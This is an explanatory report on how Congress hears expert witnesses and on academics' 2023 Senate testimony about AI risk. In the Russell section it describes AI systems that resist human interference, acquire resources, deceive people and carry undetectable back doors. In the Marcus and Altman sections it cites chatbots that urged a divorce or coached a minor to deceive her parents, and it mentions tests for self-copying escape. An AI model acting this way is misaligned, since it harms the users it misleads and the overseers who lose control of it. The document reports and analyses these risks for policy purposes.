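# University Scientists' Testimony to the US Congress on AI Risk

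## How Congress chooses and hears expert witnesses

Since 2023, professors of computer science, law, economics and philosophy have testified to committees of the US Congress about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and what the law should require of the people who build and sell it. Some warned mainly of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. Others wanted Congress to start with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. Executives of AI companies often testified on the same panels and made their own requests.

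Much of what the professors said is public because they said it at hearings, which are formal committee sessions with invited witnesses and a published record. Committees in both the House of Representatives and the Senate hold hearings to gather views on legislation, oversee government agencies and investigate events. Senate committees also use them to examine the president's nominees.

### From invitation to transcript

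Witnesses need a committee's invitation to testify, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committee staff draw up names and often interview the candidates. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, then usually sends a formal letter with the subject, date and place. Most people accept. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear, though subpoenas are most common in investigations. Committees generally try for a range of views, but *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), also by the Service, notes that they may invite only people who hold a particular view.

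Under House Rule XI, a committee's minority members can also call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, if a majority of those members ask the chair before the hearing ends. Congress put this right into law in 1970, four years after a joint committee recommended it as a "minimum safeguard". The Senate has a similar rule that exempts only the Appropriations Committee. Members seldom invoke either rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the House rule as a "backstop". Because the minority could force an extra day, the majority normally agrees to its witnesses beforehand. The usual result is a single panel with more witnesses chosen by the majority than by the minority. The make-up of a panel on AI therefore reflects a negotiation between the two parties' staffs. If three professors on a panel are worried about AI and one is not,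 that is very little evidence of the proportions in the field.

Each witness files full written testimony before the hearing, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the chair introduces the witnesses, and each summarizes their testimony aloud, by custom in about five minutes. Most committees do not put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings. The chair's staff may arrange the speakers so that one can answer another, or place a celebrity where the press will notice. Because the oral summary is so short, a professor's definitions, references and qualifications tend to stay in the written statement, while reporters quote the summary.

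Members then question the panel, usually alternating between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. Staff often draft the questions. After the hearing, members can send questions for the record. Witnesses answer these in writing, and committees may print the questions and answers with the transcript. Written answers can be more precise than spoken ones because witnesses have more time to think.

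The House and Senate follow somewhat different rules for this sequence. The House entries below come from two Congressional Research Service publications, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) and *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The Senate entries come from the Service's guide to witness testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

| | House | Senate |
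|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | Due in advance where practicable; committees often want it 24 to 48 hours ahead | Due at least one day ahead, except before Appropriations; committees usually want it 24 to 72 hours ahead |
| Members who must be present to take testimony | Two | One, in most committees |
| Questioning | Each member may question each witness for five minutes | No limit in the chamber's rules; several committees set their own |
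| Public record | Written statement online no later than a day after the appearance; committees usually publish transcripts but need not | Transcript or recording online within 21 business days, for any open hearing |

Individual committees add their own terms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for the 2025–2026 Congress require witnesses to file their written statements at least 24 hours before a hearing, or 48 hours if the committee gave two weeks' notice. If a witness files late, the chair may turn them away or let them answer questions without giving an opening statement.

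### What witnesses disclose

Witnesses from outside government who appear before a House committee also file a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure. The House adopted the requirement in 1997 as part of a conservative-led effort to identify witnesses who depended on federal money, according to The New Republic (2021). It extended the requirement to foreign funding in 2015, after a newspaper investigation of think tanks, and tightened the wording in January 2021. Witnesses now attach a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any foreign government money, related to the hearing's subject that they or an entity they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary (such as a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in that subject.

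A computer scientist would have to disclose a federal research grant for work on AI and a seat on the board of an AI start-up. They would not have to disclose a research gift from an AI company, or shares in one, unless they also held a fiduciary role there. The House Armed Services Committee goes further than the rest of the chamber and asks about money from any interested organisation, public or private.

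Witnesses also decide whether they represent an organisation. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a Princeton professor and chief executive of the think tank New America, testified on diplomacy in February 2021 as an individual, and so left out New America's funding from the State Department. New America later called the omission an oversight. The New Republic found that, of 70 witnesses that year from think tanks with foreign funding, only 14 said they spoke for their organisations. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, which focuses on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses since 2021 testified in a "personal capacity".

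Professors can often accurately say that they are testifying in a personal capacity, because universities seldom have positions on AI law. Michael Boskin, a Stanford economist, told The New Republic that academics commonly decline to speak for their institutions, and he attributed this to academic freedom. Boskin had testified as an individual but still listed two company directorships. However, a witness who testifies only as an individual does not have to list an institution's grants.

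The Senate has no equivalent requirement. The Judiciary Committee asks witnesses for a statement and a curriculum vitae, and its rules contain nothing about funding. A professor's financial ties to the AI industry enter the record of a Senate hearing if the professor volunteers them or a senator asks.

### Hearings, briefings and closed forums

House committees must normally announce a hearing a week ahead and hold it in public. They can close a hearing only by a recorded vote, on grounds such as national security. Senate committees must keep a transcript or recording even of a closed session, unless a majority votes otherwise.

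None of this applies to a briefing, an informal and often private session at which experts talk to members or their staff. Members can admit to not understanding something, and experts can speculate without seeing their remarks in print, but nobody outside can check what the experts said. Human Rights Watch's *You're Forgetting Some Witnesses, Mr. Chairman* (2023) makes this complaint about foreign policy, where committees had taken to hearing officials in public and civil society only in off-the-record briefings.

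A closed forum falls between the two. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed meetings on AI, called the AI Insight Forums. The public knew about them, but the rules on transcripts did not apply because they were not committee hearings. Outsiders have to rely on what the organisers and participants chose to release.

### Whom committees invited, 1960 to 2018

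In *How Are Politicians Informed*, the political scientists Ban, Park and You studied which kinds of witnesses committees call, including those from universities. They used records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They took names and affiliations from a commercial database, matched the affiliations against a list of more than a million organisations, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types. About 3 percent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation, which left 732,021.

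| Type of witness | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 24.98 |
| State and local government | 10.56 |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.81 |
| Membership associations | 9.44 |
| Corporations | 8.85 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45 |
| Nonprofits | 7.52 |
| Trade associations | 6.48 |
| Individual citizens | 2.77 |
| Labour unions | 2.29 |
| Eight smaller types together | 8.86 |

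Professors share a category with think-tank staff, so the category's 8.45 percent of witnesses, or about 62,000 in all, is a rough upper bound for professors. Ban and colleagues plot a gradual rise in the category's share over the period but give no yearly numbers. The number of witnesses heard by House committees peaked at 29,665 in the Congress of 1977 to 1979, and recent Congresses have heard about a fifth as many as those of the late 1970s. The number of professors testifying may therefore not have grown, even though the category's share did.

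Ban and colleagues also find that the mix of witnesses at House legislative hearings depends partly on whether the hearing concerns a specific bill. When it does not, committees invite relatively more federal officials and more witnesses from think tanks, universities and corporations. When it does, panels are larger and more varied, with higher shares of witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups. They suggest that the chair wants to learn about the subject early on and, once there is a bill to defend, wants to know who will support it and who will object. On that reasoning, professors should be prominent in the first hearings on a new technology, alongside company witnesses.

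The mix of witnesses also depends on whether the president's party controls the House. When it did not, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of think-tank and university witnesses, which averaged 9.3 percent, rose by two points. The drop in officials came on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses, and their share changed little on other issues. By this measure, government was divided in 2023 and 2024 and unified in 2025 and 2026. The increase in research witnesses is large relative to their average share, but it amounts to one more in every fifty witnesses, too few to notice on any single panel.

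The third condition is Congress's own capacity to find experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, studied new technologies for committees and helped them sort through competing scientific opinions until the new Republican majority in the House eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, with the other House committees before and after the change. The two committees' invitations to research witnesses fell by at least 24 percent. Ban and colleagues point to simultaneous cuts in committee staff, who find and prepare scientific witnesses. Two committees are a small test group, and something else may have changed for them at the same time. Still, both have jurisdiction over technology, and the result suggests that a committee needs some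 expertise of its own to recruit outside experts.

Ban and colleagues also tried to measure what each type of witness contributes. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted words that tend to accompany analysis, such as "data", "estimate" and "percent", as a proportion of everything a witness said. Federal officials and research witnesses scored highest, and individual citizens and religious representatives lowest. The measure is crude because it detects the vocabulary of evidence without assessing the quality of that evidence. In *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed*, the scores have a respectable correlation of 0.6 with the judgements of two human readers, but one of the top-scoring statements merely confirms that a budget proposes $100 million.

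### Who counts as an academic witness

An academic witness here is a person who held a university post when testifying to Congress. Ban and colleagues use a broader category that also includes independent think tanks.

This report counts emeritus professors as university scientists, since they keep the title and committees introduce them by it. It also counts staff of university policy centres, although some of them don't teach and write mainly for officials. It does not count scientists who have left a university for a company, whatever courtesy title the committee chair uses for them.

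Professors who have founded companies are harder to classify. A professor who has started a firm but testifies as a scholar is an academic witness with a commercial interest that readers should know about. A professor who testifies on the firm's behalf is an industry witness, a person who speaks for a company or trade association. Slaughter, who holds a chair at Princeton and runs a think tank, would count as an academic. The hearing notice does not always show why a witness was invited. A 2021 notice listed Ivo Daalder, a former ambassador to NATO, as president of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, but he told The New Republic that he was invited only because he had been ambassador. Whichever label applies, it describes the witness's post and does not guarantee independence.

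### From testimony to a bill

After a hearing, committee staff may summarise the testimony, draft further questions and begin preparing the transcript, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010). Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a professor's idea needs a member's support. A member who likes a proposal has staff turn it into legal text, and the staff may ask the witness to comment on a draft. The chair then decides whether the committee will take up the bill, and most bills go no further. If the committee does act, its members amend the text and vote on it at a meeting called a markup. If they approve the bill, it goes to the full chamber, often with a committee report that explains it. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president.

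Ban and colleagues cite earlier research finding that information from hearings changed the content of bills. It is harder to prove that one witness's testimony did so. A bill that names a professor, or a committee report that quotes the testimony, shows that the drafters had seen it. If a bill only resembles what the professor asked for, its sponsor may have taken the idea from an advocacy group, an older bill or another witness on the same panel.

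## May 2023: Gary Marcus testifies beside OpenAI and IBM

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches. Blumenthal said this was the first of several hearings on how to regulate AI that he and the panel's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had planned.

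The three witnesses were Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chair of its AI ethics board; and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the methods behind ChatGPT. The subcommittee was not considering a particular bill. All three testified under oath, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom. The official transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

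Marcus counts as an academic witness because of his emeritus title, although a later study of AI hearings classifies him as both academic and industry. Senate rules did not require him to disclose business interests, but he told the senators in his first few sentences that he had founded AI companies. Blumenthal had already mentioned that Uber bought one of them.

### From false answers to a "perfect storm"

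Marcus said he loved AI but was increasingly worried, because nobody yet knew whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. He based his argument on the systems' unreliability. Language models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), explains that this happens because OpenAI's models predict which words are likely to come next, and the likeliest words are not always accurate. Marcus gave recent examples. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another seemed to have played a role in a person's decision to end their life, and never referred them to human help. A third, released by its maker to millions of children, advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

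Marcus then warned that people would also use the systems to lie on purpose, at a scale "humanity has never seen before". He said outsiders could try to sway elections and insiders could manipulate markets. As an example, the appendix to his written statement included a conspiracy story written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He expected damage even where nobody believed the lies. A lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated, which makes it harder for a jury to decide what to believe.

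Marcus also thought chatbots could shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. Hawley had asked about a study in which a language model, adapted to the news that different groups consume, predicted their answers to opinion surveys, and he worried that campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Marcus replied that the real risk was worse, because the chatbot itself could change voters' minds. His evidence was thin at the time. He cited a Wall Street Journal article and a paper that had not been peer reviewed, and the two were probably not independent, since the article linked to the paper.

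He then summed up the companies' plan as "Trust us". OpenAI had begun with a promise to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft, and the two companies were in a search-engine battle with Google that had pushed its parent company to rush out products. Altman's written statement partly conflicts with this account, describing a nonprofit board in full control, a cap on investors' profits and no board seat for Microsoft.

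Marcus's best evidence on this point was Microsoft's release that February of Sydney, a chatbot that advised the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Meta had withdrawn a faulty system called Galactica after similar trouble, and Marcus expected Microsoft to do the same, at least for a while, but it did not. He told Senator Cory Booker that this was why he had stopped writing mainly about technical questions and started working on policy. He added that even if Altman's values were good, someone else could buy the company.

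Finally, Marcus argued that the law was not ready for AI. He said Congress had acted too slowly on social media, and bad decisions had become permanent. Its choices about AI could last for decades, perhaps centuries. He called the combination of irresponsible companies, wide deployment, weak regulation and unreliable systems a "perfect storm".

Senators from both parties already agreed with Marcus about social media, and several had said so before he spoke. Altman questioned the comparison. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that ChatGPT needs a different response because it is a tool that one person uses to produce text, which then spreads through other services. Montgomery disagreed with Marcus's larger premise, saying that these systems "are within our control today".

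### What Marcus asked for

Marcus made his requests in his opening statement, in his reply to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, and in his answers to questions for the record, which he filed on 13 June as *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). Kennedy had told the witnesses to imagine being "queen or king for a day" and to name two or three specific reforms in plain English.

| Subject | Opening statement | Reply to Kennedy | Written answers |
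|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Independent scientists get access, as part of an evaluation like a clinical trial | A safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) before widespread deployment | An FDA-like regime that weighs risks and benefits of large-scale deployment |
| After release | None | A "nimble monitoring agency" that can call products back | Compulsory audits for bias, misinformation and similar problems |
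| Research | None | Funding for AI that can reason about what it is doing, and for AI safety | Funding for AI that can reason about human values |
| International body | Eventually something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, for AI safety | None | Work towards a global agency to coordinate policy |
| Tracing harm | None | None | Licensing and watermarking of AI systems, so that liability can be traced |
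| Training data | None, though he complained that current systems were not transparent | None | Far greater transparency, as a legal requirement |

He also called for a Cabinet-level organisation in answer to Dick Durbin, the full committee's chair. He said existing agencies could each handle some of the risks, but there were too many risks and too much to keep up with for any of them to do it part-time. In his written answers, he proposed that this body coordinate the existing agencies and find gaps between their powers.

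In his written answers, Marcus also gave some detail on the comparison with drug approval. Before releasing a system widely, a company would have to submit a safety case, meaning an argument backed by evidence that the product is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Marcus wanted the same approach for driverless cars and large fleets of robots. He did not set a threshold for how many users would make a release large. At the hearing he suggested, as an illustration, that releasing a system to a million or ten million people without such a review might be acceptable, but releasing it to 100 million would not.

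Some of Marcus's written requests went well beyond what he had said at the hearing. Blumenthal had asked how AI companies should treat the artists, journalists and scientists whose work they train on. Marcus answered that companies should use copyrighted work only if its owners opt in, and should pay for it. He proposed that after a grace period of perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and compensate their sources would lose legal access to all copyrighted material. Government inspectors would be able to check, at the company's expense, whether a given work was in a training set. He told Durbin that he saw no immediate way to guarantee children's safety with chatbots, and that Congress should consider an age limit.

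### Licences for models, rules for uses

Altman asked for regulation, and Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman wanted a new agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence from any company that broke its safety standards. Models would have to pass tests before release, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

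When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence, Altman said the easiest threshold to write into law was the amount of computing power used in training. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Either way, he wanted to exempt start-ups, academic researchers and most open-source projects.

Montgomery wanted what IBM calls "precision regulation", in which the law governs uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), compares AI to a wrench, which falls under different safety rules when a worker uses it on an aeroplane than on a desk. She said Congress should define high-risk uses, such as credit, hiring and policing, and require companies to assess their systems for bias and other effects before using them for these purposes.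 She also said people should always know when they are dealing with a machine. She called it "a serious error" to regulate generative AI itself.

These proposals would have treated ChatGPT very differently. Under Marcus's scheme, OpenAI would have needed approval before offering it to the public on the scale it did. Altman's licences would not have covered it. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that they were for the much more powerful systems to come, and his answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2023), limit them to "future generations" of the most capable models. Montgomery would have regulated it according to its use, with almost no oversight for a restaurant recommendation and a lot for a mortgage decision.

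Each approach has a weakness. Hirono pointed out that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses may not know in advance which rules apply. Altman conceded that a threshold based on computing power would need regular revision, and he could give only rough examples of the capability threshold he preferred. Marcus's rule is easier to apply, since companies know how many users they have, but it could miss a dangerous model with few users unless the agency monitoring for new risks caught it.

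### Where the witnesses agreed and divided

All three witnesses wanted companies to publish information about how their systems perform, and none claimed that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for other people's content, should protect AI companies. Altman also supported Marcus's proposal for an international agency. In *Controlling AI* (2023), Marcus recalls that Altman told him so just before the hearing, and that he replied that Altman should tell the Senate but did not expect him to. During Durbin's questions, Altman asked to speak and endorsed the idea, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards for other countries because of its influence over the supply of advanced chips.

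The sharpest public disagreement was over whether to create a new federal agency. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked each witness. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she didn't think so, and Graham said he could not understand how anyone could hold that view about such a powerful technology. She partly conceded later, when Booker compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and asked if she could imagine needing something similar.

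A week later, Montgomery argued the opposite in The Hill. In *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, she wrote that a new agency would take years to build and would know nothing about railways or any other industry in which companies use AI. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency", with more money for expertise and a central office to advise them. Her argument is strong where the danger comes from a particular use, such as a train's control system, but it applies less well to a general-purpose chatbot that gives both medical and legal advice. Senator Chris Coons had also objected at the hearing that the existing agencies lacked both resources and legal powers, and Montgomery had agreed.

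The two companies disagreed about training data. IBM's Montgomery wanted the law to make developers disclose the data they train on, and so did Marcus. He gave the senators a technical reason as well as a political one. To judge how good a model is, researchers have to know whether it can handle new problems or has only memorised old ones. If the test questions were in its training data, a high score is weak evidence of its ability. Scientists therefore can't produce a trustworthy safety label for a model without knowing what it was trained on. Marcus said of GPT-4, "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not."

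Altman did not take up the point. In June, Senator Thom Tillis asked him in writing what records OpenAI kept of copyrighted works in its training data. Altman answered that it kept records of its "development activities", and that most of the public material came from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. He supported disclosure requirements for future models, but as a way to inform policymakers, and he stressed that the information must be kept secure.

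The witnesses also differed on who should provide outside scrutiny. OpenAI had hired or invited experts to test GPT-4 before its release, and Altman told Kennedy he would make independent audits compulsory. Under Montgomery's proposal, companies would mostly assess themselves and attest to the result. Marcus wanted scientists with no tie to the company to see the system before the public did and to help governments write the rules. That would also give people like him more influence, but the case for it does not depend on who benefits, because a company that chooses its own testers can avoid asking them awkward questions.

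Hawley thought all of this was too complicated. He said agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked why people shouldn't simply be allowed to sue. Marcus said lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers rich and be too slow, since a case can take a decade. He added that existing law deals poorly with some harms, such as a foreign government producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley asked if he really thought the courts were slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways he did, but that he wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool among several.

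In their written answers, the three witnesses disagreed about liability. Altman wanted AI companies, the firms that build on their models and the users to share it according to what each controlled. Under his approach, a court would consider whether the user had broken the company's rules. Marcus wanted companies to be liable for harms they cause indirectly, including when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots. Montgomery wrote in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023) that no new framework is necessary because judges can resolve most cases under existing law.

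Montgomery's answers also withdrew her agreement at the hearing that individuals should be able to sue. When Blumenthal suggested that IBM's support for a duty of care fitted with letting them do so, she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, IBM asked for enforcement by agencies "rather than through a private right of action", so individuals could not sue under the new law. It also asked for federal preemption of similar state laws. Neither request was in Montgomery's opening statement, and people who only watched the hearing would have missed them.

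### Long-term risk and the pause letter

Most of the hearing was about harms that were already happening or seemed close. Blumenthal brought up Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied that he expected AI to replace some jobs and create better ones. Marcus pointed out to the chair that Altman had not answered. He did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and thought the senators should find out what was. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not say how.

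Marcus thought artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would eventually replace a large share of jobs, and guessed that it might be 50 years away. He said AI that substantially improves itself could arrive in two years or in 20. Near the end he complained that the panel had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He wanted Congress to plan for machines that do more than hold conversations, though he did not think the world had reached that stage. Altman agreed, and thought such systems might not be very far away.

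Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that had called for a six-month moratorium on AI development. Marcus corrected Hawley's description, saying that the letter covered only systems more advanced than GPT-4 and supported research on making AI trustworthy. He then distanced himself from its main demand, saying he would let research continue but pause deployment to very large numbers of people until companies could show that a system was safe. When Booker said that nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed and explained that he had signed to draw attention to the problem. Altman said the letter's approach was wrong because the decision to stop should depend on safety tests rather than the calendar. Montgomery doubted a pause was practical.

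Marcus had already defended the letter in *The Open Letter Controversy*, where he accepted that some of its language was hype but argued that this did not weaken the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing on an unprecedented scale. His position was more moderate than his signature suggested, and the hearing shows why a professor's spoken answers can matter more than the petitions they sign.

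### Regulatory capture and the critics

Senator Peter Welch, who planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital regulator, asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman warned that it might slow American companies while China caught up, or burden small firms with rules only large ones could meet. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He said the government might appear to act while only keeping smaller competitors out.

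By June, Marcus's main worry had become that governments were spending too much time with technology executives and too little with independent scientists. He wrote on 12 June that the senators' humility and the agreement between the two parties had thrilled him, but he pointed to a May meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and company leaders as an example of the imbalance. He argued that if the large companies wrote the rules without outside input, the rules would probably be wrong. He called for, at a minimum, approval before large-scale deployment, outside audits afterwards, use of copyrighted material only with the owner's consent, labels on machine-generated content, and strong liability laws.

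In the same article, Marcus considered whether Altman really wanted regulation, as many people were asking. He had told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting beside him. He still thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but no longer thought it mattered much. Microsoft, he understood from rumours, had access to all of OpenAI's models, and its chief executive wanted to move fast regardless of Altman's fears. He also pointed out that Microsoft was calling for transparency while its search engine, Bing, ran on a model whose training data scientists could not examine.

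Marcus's own proposals had critics too. An online forum post, *Regulate Us!*, argued that the FDA was a bad model because its slow approvals had caused many deaths. The post wrongly credits Altman with Marcus's idea for a Cabinet-level agency and describes the industry witnesses as unanimous, though Montgomery opposed a single regulator. Its objection is still serious, because delaying a useful product also does harm. In his written answers, Marcus partly addressed this by proposing to exempt small releases from most scrutiny, but he did not say how long a review might take or who would measure the harm from delay.

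People who worried about loss of control had a different complaint. In *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, published the same day on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Diziet (2023) observed that the discussion dwelt on near-term effects such as jobs, bias and copyright, and that Altman had not been explicit about the graver risks he had described elsewhere. That is a fair description of Altman's testimony. Marcus did raise those risks, but only in a few sentences. He told TechCrunch after the hearing that the panel had also missed enforcement, national security and autonomous weapons. He had forgotten that Graham asked Altman whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, and that Altman said it could and that "we shouldn't allow that".

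POLITICO's *One critic's case for why artificial intelligence is actually dumb* noted that Marcus seemed to contradict himself by wanting strict laws for a technology he did not think was very smart. But in his testimony he compared the systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", and a system can be all three without being very intelligent. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to 100 million people is dangerous because it is often wrong and so many people use it. This argument depends on the systems staying unreliable, so the case for regulating very capable AI needs other reasons, which Marcus mentioned only briefly.

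Marcus kept arguing for independent oversight. In 2024, GeekWire reported him warning again that government leaders met company leaders without any independent scientists present. Altman returned to Congress in May 2025 for the first time in two years and stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). He had raised the same danger in his 2023 answer to Welch, but at that time he was asking for the agency that might cause it. In October 2025, Marcus was still disputing the claim that regulation stifles innovation, as Zuckerman (2025) recounts in *Govern or be governed*. He said that if an airline asked for deregulation so that it could innovate, you would probably choose not to fly with it.

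## July 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on losing control of AI

Ten weeks after Marcus complained that the May panel had hardly talked about long-term risk, Blumenthal's subcommittee returned to the subject. At its hearing of 25 July 2023, "Principles for Regulation", two professors and one company head testified, the reverse of the balance in May. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

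All three witnesses had signed a one-sentence public statement that spring ranking the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter that Hawley asked Marcus about in May. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a critical study of the subcommittee's AI hearings, classes Bengio as both academic and industry, and Russell as academic only. Nobody on the panel doubted that loss of control was a serious risk, though each witness described it differently.

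Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable in his opening remarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

### The goal of AI research and its price

Russell began by telling the senators that AI research has aimed from its earliest days at general-purpose AI, meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. His written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives, such as checkmate in chess or a destination in a navigation app. The definition does not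 require consciousness. A chess player loses to a stronger opponent because of the opponent's competence, and Russell thought people could lose to machines in the same way.

He did not believe chatbots had reached the goal. Language models were "a piece of the puzzle", he said, but researchers did not yet know what shape the piece was. In writing, he said that as of mid-2023 the models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, could not deliberate at length before answering, and still got multi-digit addition wrong. He thought more data and computing power would probably not be enough, and that the field also needed ways for systems to keep a consistent internal picture of the world, build up knowledge over time, and plan far ahead.

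Russell would not predict when researchers would find these things, but he warned against assuming it would take long. He gave the example of Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper and worked out the nuclear chain reaction. Blumenthal quoted Rutherford's remark to the panel before asking his first question.

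Russell then told the senators he had estimated a "cash value of at least $14 quadrillion" for general-purpose AI. He did not explain the calculation at the hearing and gave it one sentence in his written testimony. The full calculation is in his 2022 essay *If We Succeed*. It starts from a thought experiment in which general-purpose AI gives everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion, a gain of $674 trillion a year. Economists value future income less than income today, and Russell used a discount rate of 5 percent a year. At that rate, gaining $674 trillion every year forever is worth $674 trillion divided by 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

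The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For his main figure, Russell assumed that the whole gain arrives at once. He calculated that the value would fall to $9.4 quadrillion if the gain phased in over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion over twenty. Doubling the discount rate would halve the total. He also set politics and economics aside, though he accepted that companies or countries might hoard the technology and that land would stay scarce. The total is the value of success and doesn't account for how likely success is, and the senators could easily have taken "cash value" to mean something firmer.

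Russell used the figure to explain why companies would be so hard to stop, calling it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". In his written testimony he cited a report that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to build general-purpose AI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, for the same period. At the hearing he put the investment at roughly $10 billion a month, about 50% more than the monthly rate in his written testimony.

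### Power over machines stronger than their makers

After describing AI's potential benefits, Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. He reminded the senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had said in 1951 that people should expect such machines to take control. Russell compared the world's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

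Russell called the basic difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. A machine that pursues a fixed objective will likewise do what the objective rewards, even when its designers left out something they cared about. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they can find ways to prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people in pursuit of their objectives. A system would not need a body to do this, since software can already send email, buy goods and services, order synthetic DNA and hire people.

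Russell's present-day example was social media. He told the senators that recommendation algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had learned to do so "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". This claim was stronger than his evidence, which he based on theory and simulations in his written testimony. He wrote that nobody outside the companies could run the large experiments needed to test the claim because the companies would not share their data.

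Russell argued that the problem is worse with language models because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell, win office or find a partner. A model that imitates this writing well may pick up the aims behind it, and something in a conversation may then trigger one of them. He suspected this had happened with Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. His explanation is conjecture, as he acknowledged by writing that the models' principles of operation remain unknown.

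### Why an unexplained system cannot prove itself safe

For most of AI's history, engineers built systems from parts they understood and could usually predict what a change would do. With deep learning, developers instead make quintillions of small adjustments to a circuit with billions or trillions of settings until it performs well. They can look at every setting but don't know what the settings mean.

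Russell gave examples of flaws this ignorance can hide. Imperceptibly changing a few pixels can make an image-recognition system mistake an object for anything an attacker chooses. Someone who trains a network for a client can plant a back door that the client cannot detect. His own research group had shown that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual style. High scores in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar ones.

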